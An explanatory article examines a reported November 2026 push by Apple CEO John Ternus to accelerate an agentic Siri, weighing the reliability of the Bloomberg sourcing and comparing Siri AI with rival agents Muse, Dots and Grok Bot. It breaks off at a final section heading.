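# John Ternus's push for a faster, agentic Siri at Apple, November 2026

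## Siri's delay and Apple's change of leadership

John Ternus became chief executive of Apple on 1 September 2026, after a career in the company's hardware. According to *Bericht* (Rechsteiner, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman wrote on 8 November that Ternus had privately told Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, to speed up the company's AI plans. Much of the argument is about Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones since 2011. Apple had released a rebuilt version, Siri AI, only eight weeks before Gurman's report, and more than two years after first showing the public what a better Siri would do.

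### Assistants and agents

For most of its history, Siri has handled one request at a time, such as setting a timer or calling a relative. If a job has six steps, the person has to know what they are and ask for each in turn or, more likely, give up on Siri and do the job by hand.

An agent is an AI system that takes a goal from its user, works out the steps and carries them out without a new command for each one. If an airline owes someone a refund, for example, a good assistant can find the airline's last email about it when asked. An agent told to get the money back could look up the booking, fill in the claim form and send it. Some agents also handle standing tasks, which they keep working on between conversations. Such an agent would check the inbox again a week later, answer the airline's query about a missing receipt, and continue until the money arrived.

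The line between the two is blurred, because an assistant that does two or three things in response to one sentence already does a little of the planning. Two useful questions about any product are who chooses the steps and how long the software keeps working before the person has to speak again.

### The demonstration and the delay

Apple showed what it called a more personal Siri in June 2024 at WWDC, its annual developer conference. It was meant to answer questions using the user's own messages, emails and other data. The Keyword, a small technology site, reports that Apple built much of its iPhone 16 marketing around these features, then confirmed in March 2025 that they would be late. Buyers of the phone brought a class action over the missing features, which the site says Apple settled for $250 million.

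The Keyword puts the gap between promise and delivery at 15 months, roughly the time from Apple's admission of delay in March 2025 to its announcement of Siri AI in June 2026. That figure somewhat understates the wait, because customers who watched the 2024 demonstration waited 27 months for the finished software to reach ordinary iPhones.

Apple spent much of that time rebuilding Siri. According to The Keyword, a team under Mike Rockwell, who had earlier led development of Apple's Vision Pro headset, reworked Siri's architecture around large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Rockwell had only just taken charge of Siri, which John Giannandrea had overseen until March 2025. Apple had hired Giannandrea from Google in 2018 to lead its work on machine learning and AI.

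Accounts of Giannandrea's exit give different dates, mainly because he left in stages. In March 2025 Apple's leadership moved Siri from him to Rockwell, under Federighi's supervision, according to LatestLY. MacRumors' *Apple's AI Chief John Giannandrea Departs This Week* (2026), citing Gurman, reports that he also lost robotics and other AI teams, and attributes these changes to the disappointing launch of Apple Intelligence (Apple's AI features) and the continuing delays to Siri. He kept his title until December 2025, when Apple announced that he was stepping down, would stay on as an adviser and would retire in the spring of 2026. He remained on the payroll until about 15 April, when his next block of shares vested, according to 9to5Mac's *Former AI boss John Giannandrea officially leaving Apple this week*, which also draws on Gurman.

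Rechsteiner dates Giannandrea's departure to the end of 2025, when he gave up his post, and the outlets that date it to April 2026 use the date he left the company. The circumstances of his exit are less clear. Apple announced a retirement, while Gurman describes a demotion followed by a long, paid departure. Both can be true, but Giannandrea lost Siri nine months before the announcement, which fits Gurman's description better than an ordinary retirement. That description comes from press reporting, however, much of it by the same reporter who broke the story of the November meeting. Apple's announcement establishes the later dates and the retirement, but not how willingly he left.

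Amar Subramanya, an AI researcher, joined Apple as vice president of AI, reporting to Federighi. He took charge of Apple's own AI models, called the Apple Foundation Models, along with machine learning research and the AI safety and evaluation group. The rest of Giannandrea's organisation went to two other executives, Sabih Khan and Eddy Cue, so Rechsteiner's description of Federighi as the man responsible for Apple's AI since Giannandrea left is fair but simplified.

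Federighi oversees Siri's models through Subramanya and the assistant itself through Rockwell, whom *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans* (Levytam, 2026) calls the chief of Siri engineering. A chief executive with a complaint about Siri would therefore take it to Federighi.

### What Siri AI can do

Apple (2026) announced Siri AI at WWDC on 8 June 2026. The main change from the old Siri is that it can work with more of the user's own material. It can find a hotel confirmation number in an old email, a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, or photos from a recent trip. It can also search other companies' apps if their developers have connected them to Spotlight, Apple's search system.

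Siri AI can also read what is on the screen and act inside apps. In one of Apple's examples, a user receives a text about a potluck dinner, discusses with Siri what to bring, and then adds a recipe to the Notes app. Siri AI can draft an email from scratch, or edit a set of photos and share them. Users in the United States can use the iPhone's camera to have it split a restaurant bill through Apple Cash, the company's payment service. When it writes in Mail or Messages, it imitates how the user normally writes to that person, for example by using short bullet points for a manager who usually gets them. It also answers general questions from the web, and a separate Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them across the user's devices.

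Siri AI uses the Apple Foundation Models, some of which run on the device and others on servers through a system called Private Cloud Compute. Apple promises that nobody, including Apple, can see or keep the personal data that passes through this system. Apple's system orchestrator links Siri to the Spotlight index and the App Toolbox, both of which stay on the device. At its September event, Apple confirmed that some features would have usage limits because they need powerful server models, and that most paid iCloud+ plans would raise those limits, 9to5Mac reported. The limits hardly matter to someone looking up a hotel booking, but they could matter much more for software that works through a long job unattended.

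Siri AI also depends on Google. Apple did not mention Google in its June press release, but Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) describes a partnership under which Apple used Gemini, Google's family of AI models, in training the models that power Siri AI. By this account, Siri does not pass each question to Google for an answer, which is consistent with Apple's statement that Siri AI uses Apple's own models.

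The new Siri is certainly closer to an agent than the old one. AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) credits it with multi-step tasks, and editing photos and then sharing them is a small example. In the potluck conversation, though, the user still decides what happens next. Siri reads the message and offers ideas, and the recipe goes into Notes because the user wants it there.

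Apple's release notes for iOS 27, the iPhone software that brought Siri AI, support this. The notes, which 9to5Mac's *iOS 27* reproduces in full, list no feature that has Siri pursue a goal after the conversation ends. The closest is Notify Me, a feature of Apple's Safari browser that periodically checks a web page for a price change or a restocked item. This is a very limited standing task, since Safari only tells the user what has changed and the user must still make any purchase.

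### The release date

Some accounts date the new Siri to iOS 27, released on 14 September 2026, and others to iOS 27.2. Schwarzenbach (2026), in *iOS 28* for the German site Apfelpage, credits iOS 27.2 with finally bringing the smarter, personalised Siri to iPhones.

Apple's own record shows that Siri AI, including its personal features, arrived with iOS 27. Apple announced on its news site on 14 September that Siri AI "is here", the same day it announced the release of its main software updates. The iOS 27 release notes already list the personal features (use of personal data, actions in apps and awareness of the screen). On 26 October Apple announced that Siri AI was available in more languages.

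iOS 27.2 mainly made Siri AI available to more people. At launch, Siri AI worked only on devices set to English, according to *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages* (Christoffel, 2026). The update added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. It may also have added some functions, since *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates* (Washenko, 2026) describes it as adding tools, but Siri AI was already six weeks old by then. A French speaker in Canada, for example, would first have got Siri AI in late October. For others, a waiting list may have made the date less clear. In August, *Siri AI Will Have a Waitlist When iOS 27 Launches* (MacRumors, 2026) reported that users would have to join the list, and that some people had waited up to a week during the test period.

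These facts do not fully support Schwarzenbach's date. German was not among the five added languages, and iPhone owners in the European Union had no Siri AI under either version. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that obliges the largest technology platforms to open their systems to competitors. Apple, which is one party to the dispute, says that regulators turned down every proposal it made for launching Siri AI while safely supporting rival assistants. Siri AI did launch in the EU on Macs and the Vision Pro. In China, Apple held it back altogether while it dealt with regulators.

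Even where Siri AI is available, many iPhones cannot run it. It needs an iPhone 15 Pro or any model from the iPhone 16 onwards, and the most expressive voices and most accurate dictation need an even newer phone, such as the iPhone 17 Pro. So when Gurman's report appeared in November, many of Apple's customers had used Siri AI for a few weeks at most, and many others had never used it.

### John Ternus

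Ternus joined Apple's product design team in 2001. He became a vice president of hardware engineering in 2013 and joined the executive team in 2021, according to Kaohoon International's *John Ternus Named Apple CEO as Tim Cook Transitions to Executive Chairman*. By 2026 he was senior vice president in charge of all hardware engineering. All of these roles were in hardware. Federighi was his counterpart in software, and the two held the same rank until September 2026.

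Apple (2026) announced in April that Ternus, then 51 (Smith, 2026), would succeed Tim Cook as chief executive. The board's vote was unanimous, and Apple said the change followed long-term planning. Cook stayed on as chief executive through the summer to work with Ternus on the handover. On 1 September, Ternus became chief executive and joined the board. Cook became executive chairman and still helps with some of the company's business, including its dealings with governments.

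Siri AI reached the public 13 days later. Under Cook, Apple had made the decisions that shaped it: to rebuild Siri, to partner with Google, and to move Siri to Rockwell and the AI models to Federighi's organisation. Ternus had been on the executive team throughout, so he almost certainly knew about them, but he had not run Siri. The next yearly version of the iPhone software, iOS 28, will be the first that Apple develops with him in charge from the start.

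## What Bloomberg reported on 8 November 2026

Mark Gurman reported on the meeting in Power On, his weekly Bloomberg newsletter, under the title "Apple Explores Turning Siri AI Into ChatGPT Dots-Like Agent; iOS 28 Shake-Up". Gurman grouped Dots, which is OpenAI's agent, with Meta's Muse and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot. All three keep working towards a goal between conversations. News sites from Brazil to South Korea retold the story within two days, and the details below come from those retellings, not from the newsletter itself.

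Many of the retellings are third-hand. 凤凰网's *苹果AI计划曝光* (2026), from a Chinese news site, relays MacRumors. TecStudio's *Ternus cobra de Federighi aceleração no software após reunião a portas fechadas* (2026), from Brazil, relays 9to5Mac, as does Schock's *Apple* (2026), written for a German smart-home site. 송's *애플 시리, 이르면 내년 스스로 목표 쫓는 AI 에이전트로 변신…CEO가 ‘가속’ 압박* (2026), written for the South Korean site Wikitree, combines MacRumors and 9to5Mac with several smaller outlets. All the articles rest on one reporter's account, but comparing them is still useful because a phrase that appears in several languages was probably in the original.

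| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Ternus met Federighi behind closed doors in recent weeks | Unnamed people |
| Apple must "accelerate" its software roadmap | Ternus's word, as unnamed people relayed it |
| Apple must quickly go beyond necessary improvements to Siri | Ternus's demand, in uncertain wording |
| Ternus is frustrated that Apple lacks its rivals' urgency about AI | Unnamed people describing his view |
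| Apple eventually wants Siri to pursue goals as Dots and Muse do | Something Gurman heard from others |
| Siri could become more like an agent as early as 2027 | Gurman's own expectation |
| Ternus demanded an agent; Apple has a 2027 target; the agent belongs to iOS 28 | Additions by other outlets |

### The meeting

According to Rechsteiner, Ternus told Federighi in a confidential meeting that Apple had to "accelerate" its software roadmap. Ternus also wanted Apple to get the essential Siri improvements done quickly and move on.

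The retellings agree on only one word of Ternus's, "accelerate", which the German, Chinese, Korean and Portuguese versions all put in quotation marks. The second demand is less certain. 凤凰网 quotes it too, but Rechsteiner and 송 paraphrase it, so the quoted words may be Gurman's rather than Ternus's. Even "accelerate" depends on someone's memory of a private conversation.

The retellings do not explain which improvements counted as necessary. They were presumably the features Apple promised in 2024 and delivered in September 2026, perhaps along with the fixes any new release needs. If so, Ternus was asking Federighi what would come after the overdue work. This reading fits *Apple’s New CEO Isn’t Satisfied With Siri’s AI Progress* (Quintet, 2026), which describes Ternus as urging a more ambitious approach to AI.

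The outlets differ over whom Ternus was frustrated with. Rechsteiner writes that Ternus thinks Apple as a company treats AI less urgently than its competitors do, and Quintet similarly reports that he is frustrated with Apple's cautious approach. TecStudio says he is frustrated by what he sees as Federighi's own reluctance to embrace AI. Schock worked from the same 9to5Mac article as TecStudio but says the frustration is with Apple, so that version has somewhat better support. The difference matters because Ternus could be unhappy with priorities he helped set as a member of the executive team without blaming Federighi, who now runs the software. Gurman does describe Federighi as sceptical of AI, but that is a separate claim from Ternus being frustrated with him.

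The retellings differ more on whether Ternus asked for an agent at the meeting. In the closer retellings, he asks for a faster roadmap and for improvements beyond the necessary ones, while Apple's interest in an agent is a separate item in the same newsletter. 凤凰网 even introduces the meeting as a sign that Apple's ambitions may go beyond making Siri more agentic. Other outlets merged the two items. *El CEO de Apple exigiría al jefe de software una estrategia* (Montoro, 2026) opens with Ternus demanding a strategy to turn Siri into an autonomous agent. *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast* (Chawake, 2026) merges them in its headline, and its summary has him pressing "engineers" rather than Federighi.

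The reported demand covered the whole software roadmap and was broader and vaguer than the headlines suggest. Ternus very probably wants an agent, though. He had publicly endorsed agentic features a few days earlier, and it is hard to see what else "beyond necessary improvements" would mean in late 2026.

### Gurman's expectation for 2027

凤凰网 and 송 both took the passage about agents from MacRumors and translated it. Gurman writes that Dots, Muse and Grok can keep track of a goal, judge what it needs next and continue without the user starting each step. He says people have told him that Apple ultimately wants to move in the same direction, and he believes it could make Siri more like an agent as early as next year.

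The direction therefore comes from Gurman's sources, while the date is his own belief. Both translations keep this distinction, which is good evidence that the original did too. But 凤凰网's second paragraph blurs it by saying Gurman learned that the change might come next year, just before a quotation in which he says only that he believes this.

송 also reports Gurman's remark that Apple has few options, given what consumers and the market want. This suggests that Gurman based his date at least partly on his reading of the competition. None of the retellings mentions an internal schedule that includes an agent. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Siri soll 2027 zum Agenten werden*, adds from the newsletter that what a more agentic Siri would look like is still open, and that Apple may not pursue the plans at all.

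Some outlets reported the expectation as a plan. TecStudio says Apple plans to release a proactive agent in 2027. Prior (2026), in *Apple (NASDAQ*, writes that Apple "is targeting" agentic functions as early as next year and that Federighi has the task of leading the push. A target implies that managers have agreed on a date and a team is working towards it, but neither detail appears in the closer retellings. Prior also quotes the investment analyst Gene Munster and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, but their opinions come from their own writing and add no evidence about the meeting.

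The headline of MacDailyNews' *Apple explores agentic AI for Siri so it can finish tasks* (2026) places the agent in iOS 28, expected in 2027, but the article calls the plans exploratory and notes that Apple has confirmed no timeline or features. Its examples of what Siri might do, such as tracking a refund or putting together a weekly summary, illustrate standing tasks rather than planned features.

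An agentic Siri could plausibly be part of iOS 28, since a large change to Siri in 2027 would normally go into that year's main release. However, Gurman's title uses a semicolon to separate the agent from the "iOS 28 Shake-Up", which concerns Apple's development schedule. 송 reports that Gurman treats iOS 28 as the next major milestone, but adds that nobody has confirmed it will include an agentic Siri. Apple has not announced an agentic Siri for any version.

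### "As fast as possible" and "promising"

The claims that Ternus wanted agentic features "as fast as possible" and called the coming capabilities "promising" need particular care, because both attribute specific wording to him.

The nearest match for "as fast as possible" is a headline, MobileSyrup's *Apple pushing to get more agentic Siri ASAP* (2026). It refers to Apple, not Ternus, and "ASAP" is not in quotation marks. Chawake's "he wants it fast" and Quintet's statement that Ternus "isn't satisfied" are also headline writers' summaries. None of the fuller accounts of the newsletter reports Ternus saying "as fast as possible" about agents or anything else.

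The phrase "as fast as possible" would also change the meaning of what Ternus reportedly said. A manager who wants a team to accelerate wants it to go faster than it is now, but may still insist on every existing safeguard. "As fast as possible" suggests that speed comes first, which would be hard to reconcile with Ternus's public remarks in the same period, in which he attached a condition to agentic features.

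There is even less evidence that Ternus said "promising". The fuller accounts of the newsletter don't attribute the word to him, whether about agents, Siri AI or the features in testing. Another possible source is Apple's earnings call on 2 November, his first as chief executive, where he spoke warmly about Siri. According to 송, he called Siri AI the assistant that Apple had always wanted to build, and told analysts that its architecture left room to add agentic functions over time. Prior quotes him on its "modern orchestrator-driven architecture", a reference to Apple's system orchestrator.

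Ternus doesn't use the word "promising" in either account of the call, so this evidence doesn't support attributing it to him, though saying he considers the technology promising might be a fair summary of those remarks. Both phrases are best read as paraphrase unless a transcript or the newsletter's own text shows otherwise.

### Before or after the earnings call

The accounts do not give a date for the meeting. 凤凰网, Montoro and 송 place it in recent weeks, and Quintet writes only that it was recent. The newsletter came out six days after the earnings call, so "recent weeks" fits a meeting in October better than one in the first week of November but does not rule out the later date.

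It is unclear from the retellings whether the meeting came before or after the call. If it came before, Ternus had already pressed Federighi for more when he gave analysts his measured account of Siri's future. If it came after, the analysts' interest in agents may have helped prompt the meeting. Any claim that Ternus was reacting to the call, or hiding an earlier quarrel during it, is therefore a guess.

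The accounts disagree about whether Ternus's public and private positions conflict. Montoro contrasts his optimistic public statements with a much more critical view inside the company, and says he knows Apple is still behind. Prior likewise contrasts the internal urgency with Ternus's composure on the call, where he suggested that Siri would expand gradually. 송, however, reads the call as a public hint in the same direction as the internal push.

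송's reading is closer to what Ternus has said on record. AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026), published five days before the newsletter, reports him saying that Apple wants Siri AI to offer agentic tools, but only once it can be sure that users truly understand the risks. Siri's direction was therefore already public, and Gurman added that Ternus was impatient with the pace. The two reports are compatible, because a chief executive can push a subordinate to hurry without promising investors a date. Apple had particular reason not to promise one, having recently settled a lawsuit over Siri features that it advertised too early.

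### How reliable the account is

Everything known about the meeting comes through Gurman, who does not name his sources. It is unclear from the retellings how many people described the meeting to him or whether any of them attended. Quintet attributes Ternus's frustration to "people familiar with the situation", which could mean a participant, an assistant or a colleague who heard about it later. People who talk to a reporter about a disagreement between their bosses often favour one side, which can slant their account even when its facts are correct.

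Gurman's record on Apple's personnel is strong. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) said he had reported accurately on the company for years, thanks to sources deep inside it. The same article cites his judgement that Ternus had become "the most likely heir apparent" once Jeff Williams, then chief operating officer, gave up his operational duties that July. Gurman was right: Apple named Ternus as its next chief executive six months after the article, though other observers and Apple insiders had long expected this too.

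His newsroom's reporting on Siri has been right about the product but less reliable about dates. Bloomberg's *Apple’s iOS 27 Siri Overhaul and AI Features Previewed in Images* (2026) came out on 28 May, 11 days before Apple's announcement. It showed a redesigned Siri and a new chatbot-style app, based on information Bloomberg had seen and on people who asked not to be named. Apple announced a separate Siri app in June.

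An earlier Bloomberg report turned out to be partly right. According to The Shortcut's *Apple is reportedly turning Siri into an AI chatbot with iOS 27*, Bloomberg expected a first AI upgrade to Siri in iOS 26.4 and a chatbot in iOS 27. The chatbot did arrive in iOS 27, but so did the personal features that customers had been waiting for, rather than in iOS 26.4. Apple may have changed its plans after Bloomberg's sources spoke, in which case the report was accurate when it appeared. Either way, a forecast of when Apple will release a Siri feature deserves less confidence than a description of what it is building, and the 2027 date is a forecast that Gurman himself presents as a belief.

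Gurman's record also has limited bearing on the meeting. Apple's announcements eventually showed whether he was right about Ternus's promotion and the Siri app, but no product launch will show what Ternus told Federighi in private. A good record makes it likely that Gurman has real sources close to the top of the company, but it cannot show that they remembered the conversation correctly or reported its tone fairly.

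In January 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Federighi had taken direct charge of Apple's AI organisation, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Strategy Firms Up Under Craig Federighi* (2026). This independently supports the claim that he was responsible for AI, but it is not evidence that the meeting happened. The same report said Apple was speeding up its overhaul of Siri under Federighi by relying on outside models, which is slightly at odds with the portrayal of him as holding AI back.

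The meeting probably took place, and Ternus probably asked for a faster pace. It is much less certain how heated the meeting was or how far apart the two men are. AppleInsider's more cautious headline, *Apple leadership may have differing views on AI strategy* (2026), fits the evidence better than headlines in which Ternus issues demands.

Small errors in the retellings are another reason to be careful with details that appear in only one of them. TecStudio writes that Ternus had barely completed a year as chief executive, but he had held the job for less than ten weeks. Montoro writes that Apple dismissed its previous AI chief, but Apple announced the departure as a retirement.

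### Apple's response

On the day the newsletter came out, Schock noted that Apple had not commented and called the report unconfirmed. Rechsteiner, Prior and MacDailyNews also included no statement from Apple, Ternus or Federighi in the accounts they published over the next two days. Apple rarely discusses reports about its internal meetings, so its silence is weak evidence either way.

Evidence about the agent, rather than the meeting, came 12 days after the newsletter. *Apple wants to turn Siri into your personal AI agent* (Pandey, 2026) reported on new Apple job listings that point to a personal agent able to complete complex tasks for its user, in competition with Muse and Dots. Because the listings come from Apple, they support the direction Gurman described without relying on his sources. They do not confirm his date, and Apple may be some time away from releasing an agent it is still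 hiring people to build.

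## The case for moving faster

Apple's job listings and Ternus's public remarks both suggest that the company plans to build an agent, so the main question is how fast to move. The case for hurrying is that three large companies already sell assistants that can work towards a goal for days at a time, and people who get used to one will probably expect the same from the assistant built into their phone. This holds regardless of what Ternus said to Federighi. Apple needed 27 months to deliver the Siri it showed in 2024. If it spends another year repairing that version, the result will be good but behind what its competitors offer.

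The launch dates give this argument some support. SpaceXAI, which some accounts still call xAI, launched Grok Bot on 11 August 2026. Meta followed with Muse on 8 September and OpenAI with Dots on 29 September. Apple released its overdue assistant, Siri AI, on 14 September, within the same seven weeks in which its competitors began selling agents.

Ternus has acknowledged the gap himself. Herrera (2026), in *Apple’s new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over*, reports that on the 2 November earnings call he described Siri as "primarily request-based today" and called agentic capabilities "promising tools for users". So "promising" is Ternus's own word, but he used it publicly with analysts, and there is still no sign that he used it with Federighi.

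### How Grok Bot, Muse and Dots work

All three agents run in a data centre, so they can keep working when the user's phone is off. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a virtual machine for each user, a walled-off part of a larger server that behaves like a separate computer. Muse can open websites and fill in forms in the machine's own browser. It continues long jobs after the user closes the app, and contacts the user when something changes or when it needs approval.

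Dots work in much the same way. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that each Dot has its own cloud computer, which the user can open at any time to see what the Dot is doing. A Dot can reach more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins and, with permission, work directly on its owner's laptop.

Grok Bot gives the user a team of agents, which SpaceXAI calls Bots. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), the Bots share one cloud computer, message each other and divide up the work, often with one Bot managing the rest. Cursor, the coding-software company that launched the product with SpaceXAI, adds in its own *Introducing Grok Bot* that the computer keeps the Bots' files and logins between jobs. The Bots connect to an app directly if it allows that. Otherwise they rely on computer use, which means reading the screen, clicking and typing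 as a person does, so they can also use a small landlord's website that nobody has adapted for AI.

Memory lets these products act without a new request. Muse remembers details that a person mentioned only once, though users can tell it to forget things. In one of Meta's examples, it recalls friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. Dots learn their owner's preferences from feedback and keep the context of a project when the conversation moves from ChatGPT to Slack. A Grok Bot can watch someone do a job once, save the steps as a routine and run it alone the next time. SpaceXAI says its Bots can also follow up on email threads and handoffs that the user has neglected. Siri AI has plenty of personal material to draw on, but it uses that material to answer requests, while these agents also use what they remember to decide what to do next.

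The makers differ more on permission:

- Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval.
- A Dot with no assigned task looks for ways to help, but its connections to the user's apps are read-only while it does so. Actions that could affect an account or share information have to pass an automatic review. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, adds that users can write their own rules to block an action or require approval for it, and that changing a password always stays with the user.
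- Grok Bot is the loosest, at least as SpaceXAI presents it. Bots return "only" when something needs approval, and they are supposed to learn over time when to ask. One employee in the launch post is pleased to have stopped verifying a Bot's work.

### Two weeks of chasing a refund

Suppose the airline in the earlier refund example has cancelled a flight and the promised money has not arrived. The table shows the next two weeks, first with Siri AI as it stood in November 2026 and then with an agent that asks before it sends anything.

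| Day | With Siri AI | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks Siri to find the airline's email, fills in the claim form on its website and asks for a reminder in a week | The user sets the goal and connects an inbox and a bank account. The agent finds the booking, fills in the form and asks before submitting it |
| 5 | The airline asks for a receipt. The user has to see the email, ask Siri to find the receipt and send a reply | The agent sees the email, finds the receipt, drafts a reply and asks before sending it |
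| 8 | The reminder appears. The user checks the bank account, finds nothing and asks Siri to draft a complaint | The agent checks the account, finds nothing, drafts a complaint and asks before sending it |
| 11 | The airline promises payment within three days. The user reads the email and asks for another reminder | The agent notes the new date and waits |
| 14 | The user checks the account and finds the money | The agent finds the money, checks the amount and tells the user |

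The user has something to do on all five days with Siri AI but on only three with the agent, and on two of those only has to say yes. With Siri AI, the claim form is manual because Apple has no computer-use tool, as 송 notes.

The saving in typing is modest, since Siri AI can already draft the complaint and find the receipt. What the agent mainly takes over is the noticing. If the user is busy on day 5 and misses the airline's question, the claim stalls, and Siri AI does nothing about it because nobody has asked it to. Most people who give up on a refund probably do so at a point like this, and not because the letter was too hard to write. (The price is two weeks of access to an inbox and a bank account, which is where the argument for caution begins.)

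Meta's description of Muse covers the form, the waiting and the approvals in the right-hand column, and Herrera lists checking bank statements among the things the new personal agents do. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from 2 December, gives the closest published example. A Dot finds that a television its owner bought a few weeks earlier is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

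That example comes from a company, but users have provided some evidence as well. Riley describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His Dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises a short trial by Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer. His Dot turned down a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule and answered questions from a bookkeeper. It also helped fill in an insurance broker's document, for which it found the lease, looked through city websites and checked budget papers. Newton called it highly capable.

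These cases make the refund example believable, but each is a single success over a short period. An agent has many more chances in a two-week job to misread an email or accept a voucher when its owner wanted cash. OpenAI tells users to review consequential work.

### Who can get one

Few people could use Grok Bot or Dots at first. KNTS reports in *Grok Bot brings always-on AI agents to your Mac and iPhone* that Grok Bot's early beta was limited to subscriptions costing $120 to $300 a month. Dots went first to business customers and to subscribers on ChatGPT's Pro plans, which cost $100 to $500 a month. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) also show that Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait.

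Muse is the exception, which makes it the most serious competitor for a company that sells to ordinary consumers. Meta launched it in the United States with a free tier that the company says covers most of what people need. The paid plans cost $20 and $100 a month, and Meta expects most users never to buy one, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. Newsroom America reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of the transactions it makes. If that works, Meta will have a strong reason to offer the agent for free.

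Access widened quickly during the autumn. Muse reached Japan on 23 October, according to *ターナスCEO、Appleの遅れたAI開発の「加速」を要求。SiriがAIエージェントに進化へ！* (2026), from the Japanese site すまほん!!. By 8 November, the day of Gurman's newsletter, Grok Bot was available on so many plans that Parvez called them a jumble in *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing* (2026). On 2 December, OpenAI made Dots available worldwide on the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan and opened them to subscribers in the European countries it had left out.

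OpenAI reached that point nine weeks after the first release, and added texting and more app connections in that time. Apple normally makes large changes to Siri once a year. This difference in pace is perhaps the best reason to think that repairs alone will leave Apple behind. A feature that misses iOS 28 could wait until the autumn of 2028, by which time OpenAI could have revised Dots a dozen times.

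### Evidence of demand

Gurman thinks consumers and the market leave Apple little choice. The evidence is decent about the market but thin about consumers.

Wider availability mostly shows that the makers have the computing capacity and expect to sell it. Their leaders talk as if demand will be enormous. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", and Zuckerberg has presented Muse as a future peer of Instagram and WhatsApp. Both men have a product to promote, and Altman gave no date.

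Much of the early enthusiasm also comes from offices. The testimonials in SpaceXAI's launch post are from its own staff, who use Bots for sales, invoices and software bugs. Newsroom America describes Dots as focused on work, and OpenAI's first examples included updated presentations and bug fixes. Someone who processes invoices all day has an obvious use for an agent. It's less clear how often a typical iPhone owner has a task that lasts two weeks, though OpenAI's December examples (an unexpected rise in an internet bill, a search for a flat) suggest it now wants those customers too.

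The most useful number would be the share of people who still give tasks to an agent a few months after first trying one. Meta's and SpaceXAI's launch announcements don't include user counts, which is unsurprising on launch day, and neither do OpenAI's release notes for Dots. Early usage of Dots would have been hard to interpret anyway, because OpenAI didn't count it against subscribers' allowances for the first month.

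Siri AI's own reception is slightly better evidence. Herrera reports that reviews were mixed and that, although some analysts liked the new features, the assistant was well behind both the leading chatbots and the new agents. So people who follow these products closely were already comparing Siri AI with agents in its first weeks. Ordinary users may take much longer to make that comparison, or may never make it.

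### What Apple could lose

Gene Munster, who invests in Apple, gave the bluntest warning. He wrote after the November earnings call that personalised agents are "the biggest risk to the Apple ecosystem," and he thought Apple clearly did not want to discuss them. Wamsi Mohan, an analyst at Bank of America, was milder, telling Herrera that Siri AI was much more capable than before and asking how Apple would take it to the next level. Neither man estimated the potential damage to Apple.

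Agents could, it seems, do the damage in two ways. One is by hurting Apple's services business, whose growth has been slowing. That business includes the App Store and depends on people opening apps and paying on Apple's devices. Muse can buy things in its own browser in Meta's cloud and pay through Link, a service of the payments company Stripe, so the user may never open the shop's app, see an advertisement in the App Store or use Apple Pay. An agent could also take out a digital subscription on the seller's website, where Apple is less likely to earn a commission. The sums are presumably tiny for now.

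People may also find it easier to leave the iPhone. They stay largely for convenience, because their messages, photos and habits are already in place. An agent's memory adds the same kind of convenience, but Meta or OpenAI holds it. Muse runs on both iPhones and Android phones, so people can keep using it when they switch. In late October OpenAI let ChatGPT users connect their iCloud Mail and Calendar, and a day later it began letting some American subscribers text their Dot through iMessage. Those subscribers can now have OpenAI's agent manage an Apple inbox and report back through Apple's messaging service, which leaves very little for Siri to do.

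Apple still has an advantage over its competitors because Siri AI can search the user's text conversations. OpenAI stresses that texting a Dot gives it no access to the user's other text conversations. If the flight in the refund example was part of a group trip planned over text, Siri could find who had paid for what, while a Dot would have to be told. Supporters of speed can fairly argue that Apple is wasting this advantage as long as Siri acts only on request. But the advantage also means Apple will have something distinctive to offer even if it arrives late.

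### Record iPhone sales

The obvious argument against moving faster is that customers don't seem to mind. According to Herrera, Apple's iPhone sales for the September quarter set a record, even though its AI had plainly been behind for years.

The "record sales" could be a record in revenue but not in phones sold, because Apple had raised its prices to cover the cost of scarce memory chips. But even record revenue is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers are leaving over Siri.

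The bigger problem is that the quarter ended in late September, too early for its figures to show whether agents hurt iPhone sales. By then, Muse had been available for less than three weeks and only in the United States, Grok Bot was still an expensive beta, and Dots had not launched. The next few quarters won't settle the question either, because people keep their phones for years.

Apple could do without a good chatbot of its own because people who wanted ChatGPT, which came out in 2022, installed the app on their iPhones. So far, the same is true of agents. Muse launched on the iPhone and Android together, and Grok Bot reached the iPhone before Android, so people who bought an iPhone in 2026 could still use an agent. As long as that holds, a weak Siri gives people little reason to switch phones.

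This reply is a good answer to the prediction that Apple will soon lose phone sales, but a weaker one to Munster's worry about the ecosystem around the phone. Apple could sell a record number of iPhones to people who manage their lives through Muse, and still depend on a competitor for the part of the phone its customers use most. The 2.5 billion active devices that Ternus and his colleagues pointed to on the call would still be in use, but Apple would find it harder to earn more from them.

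### Arriving late

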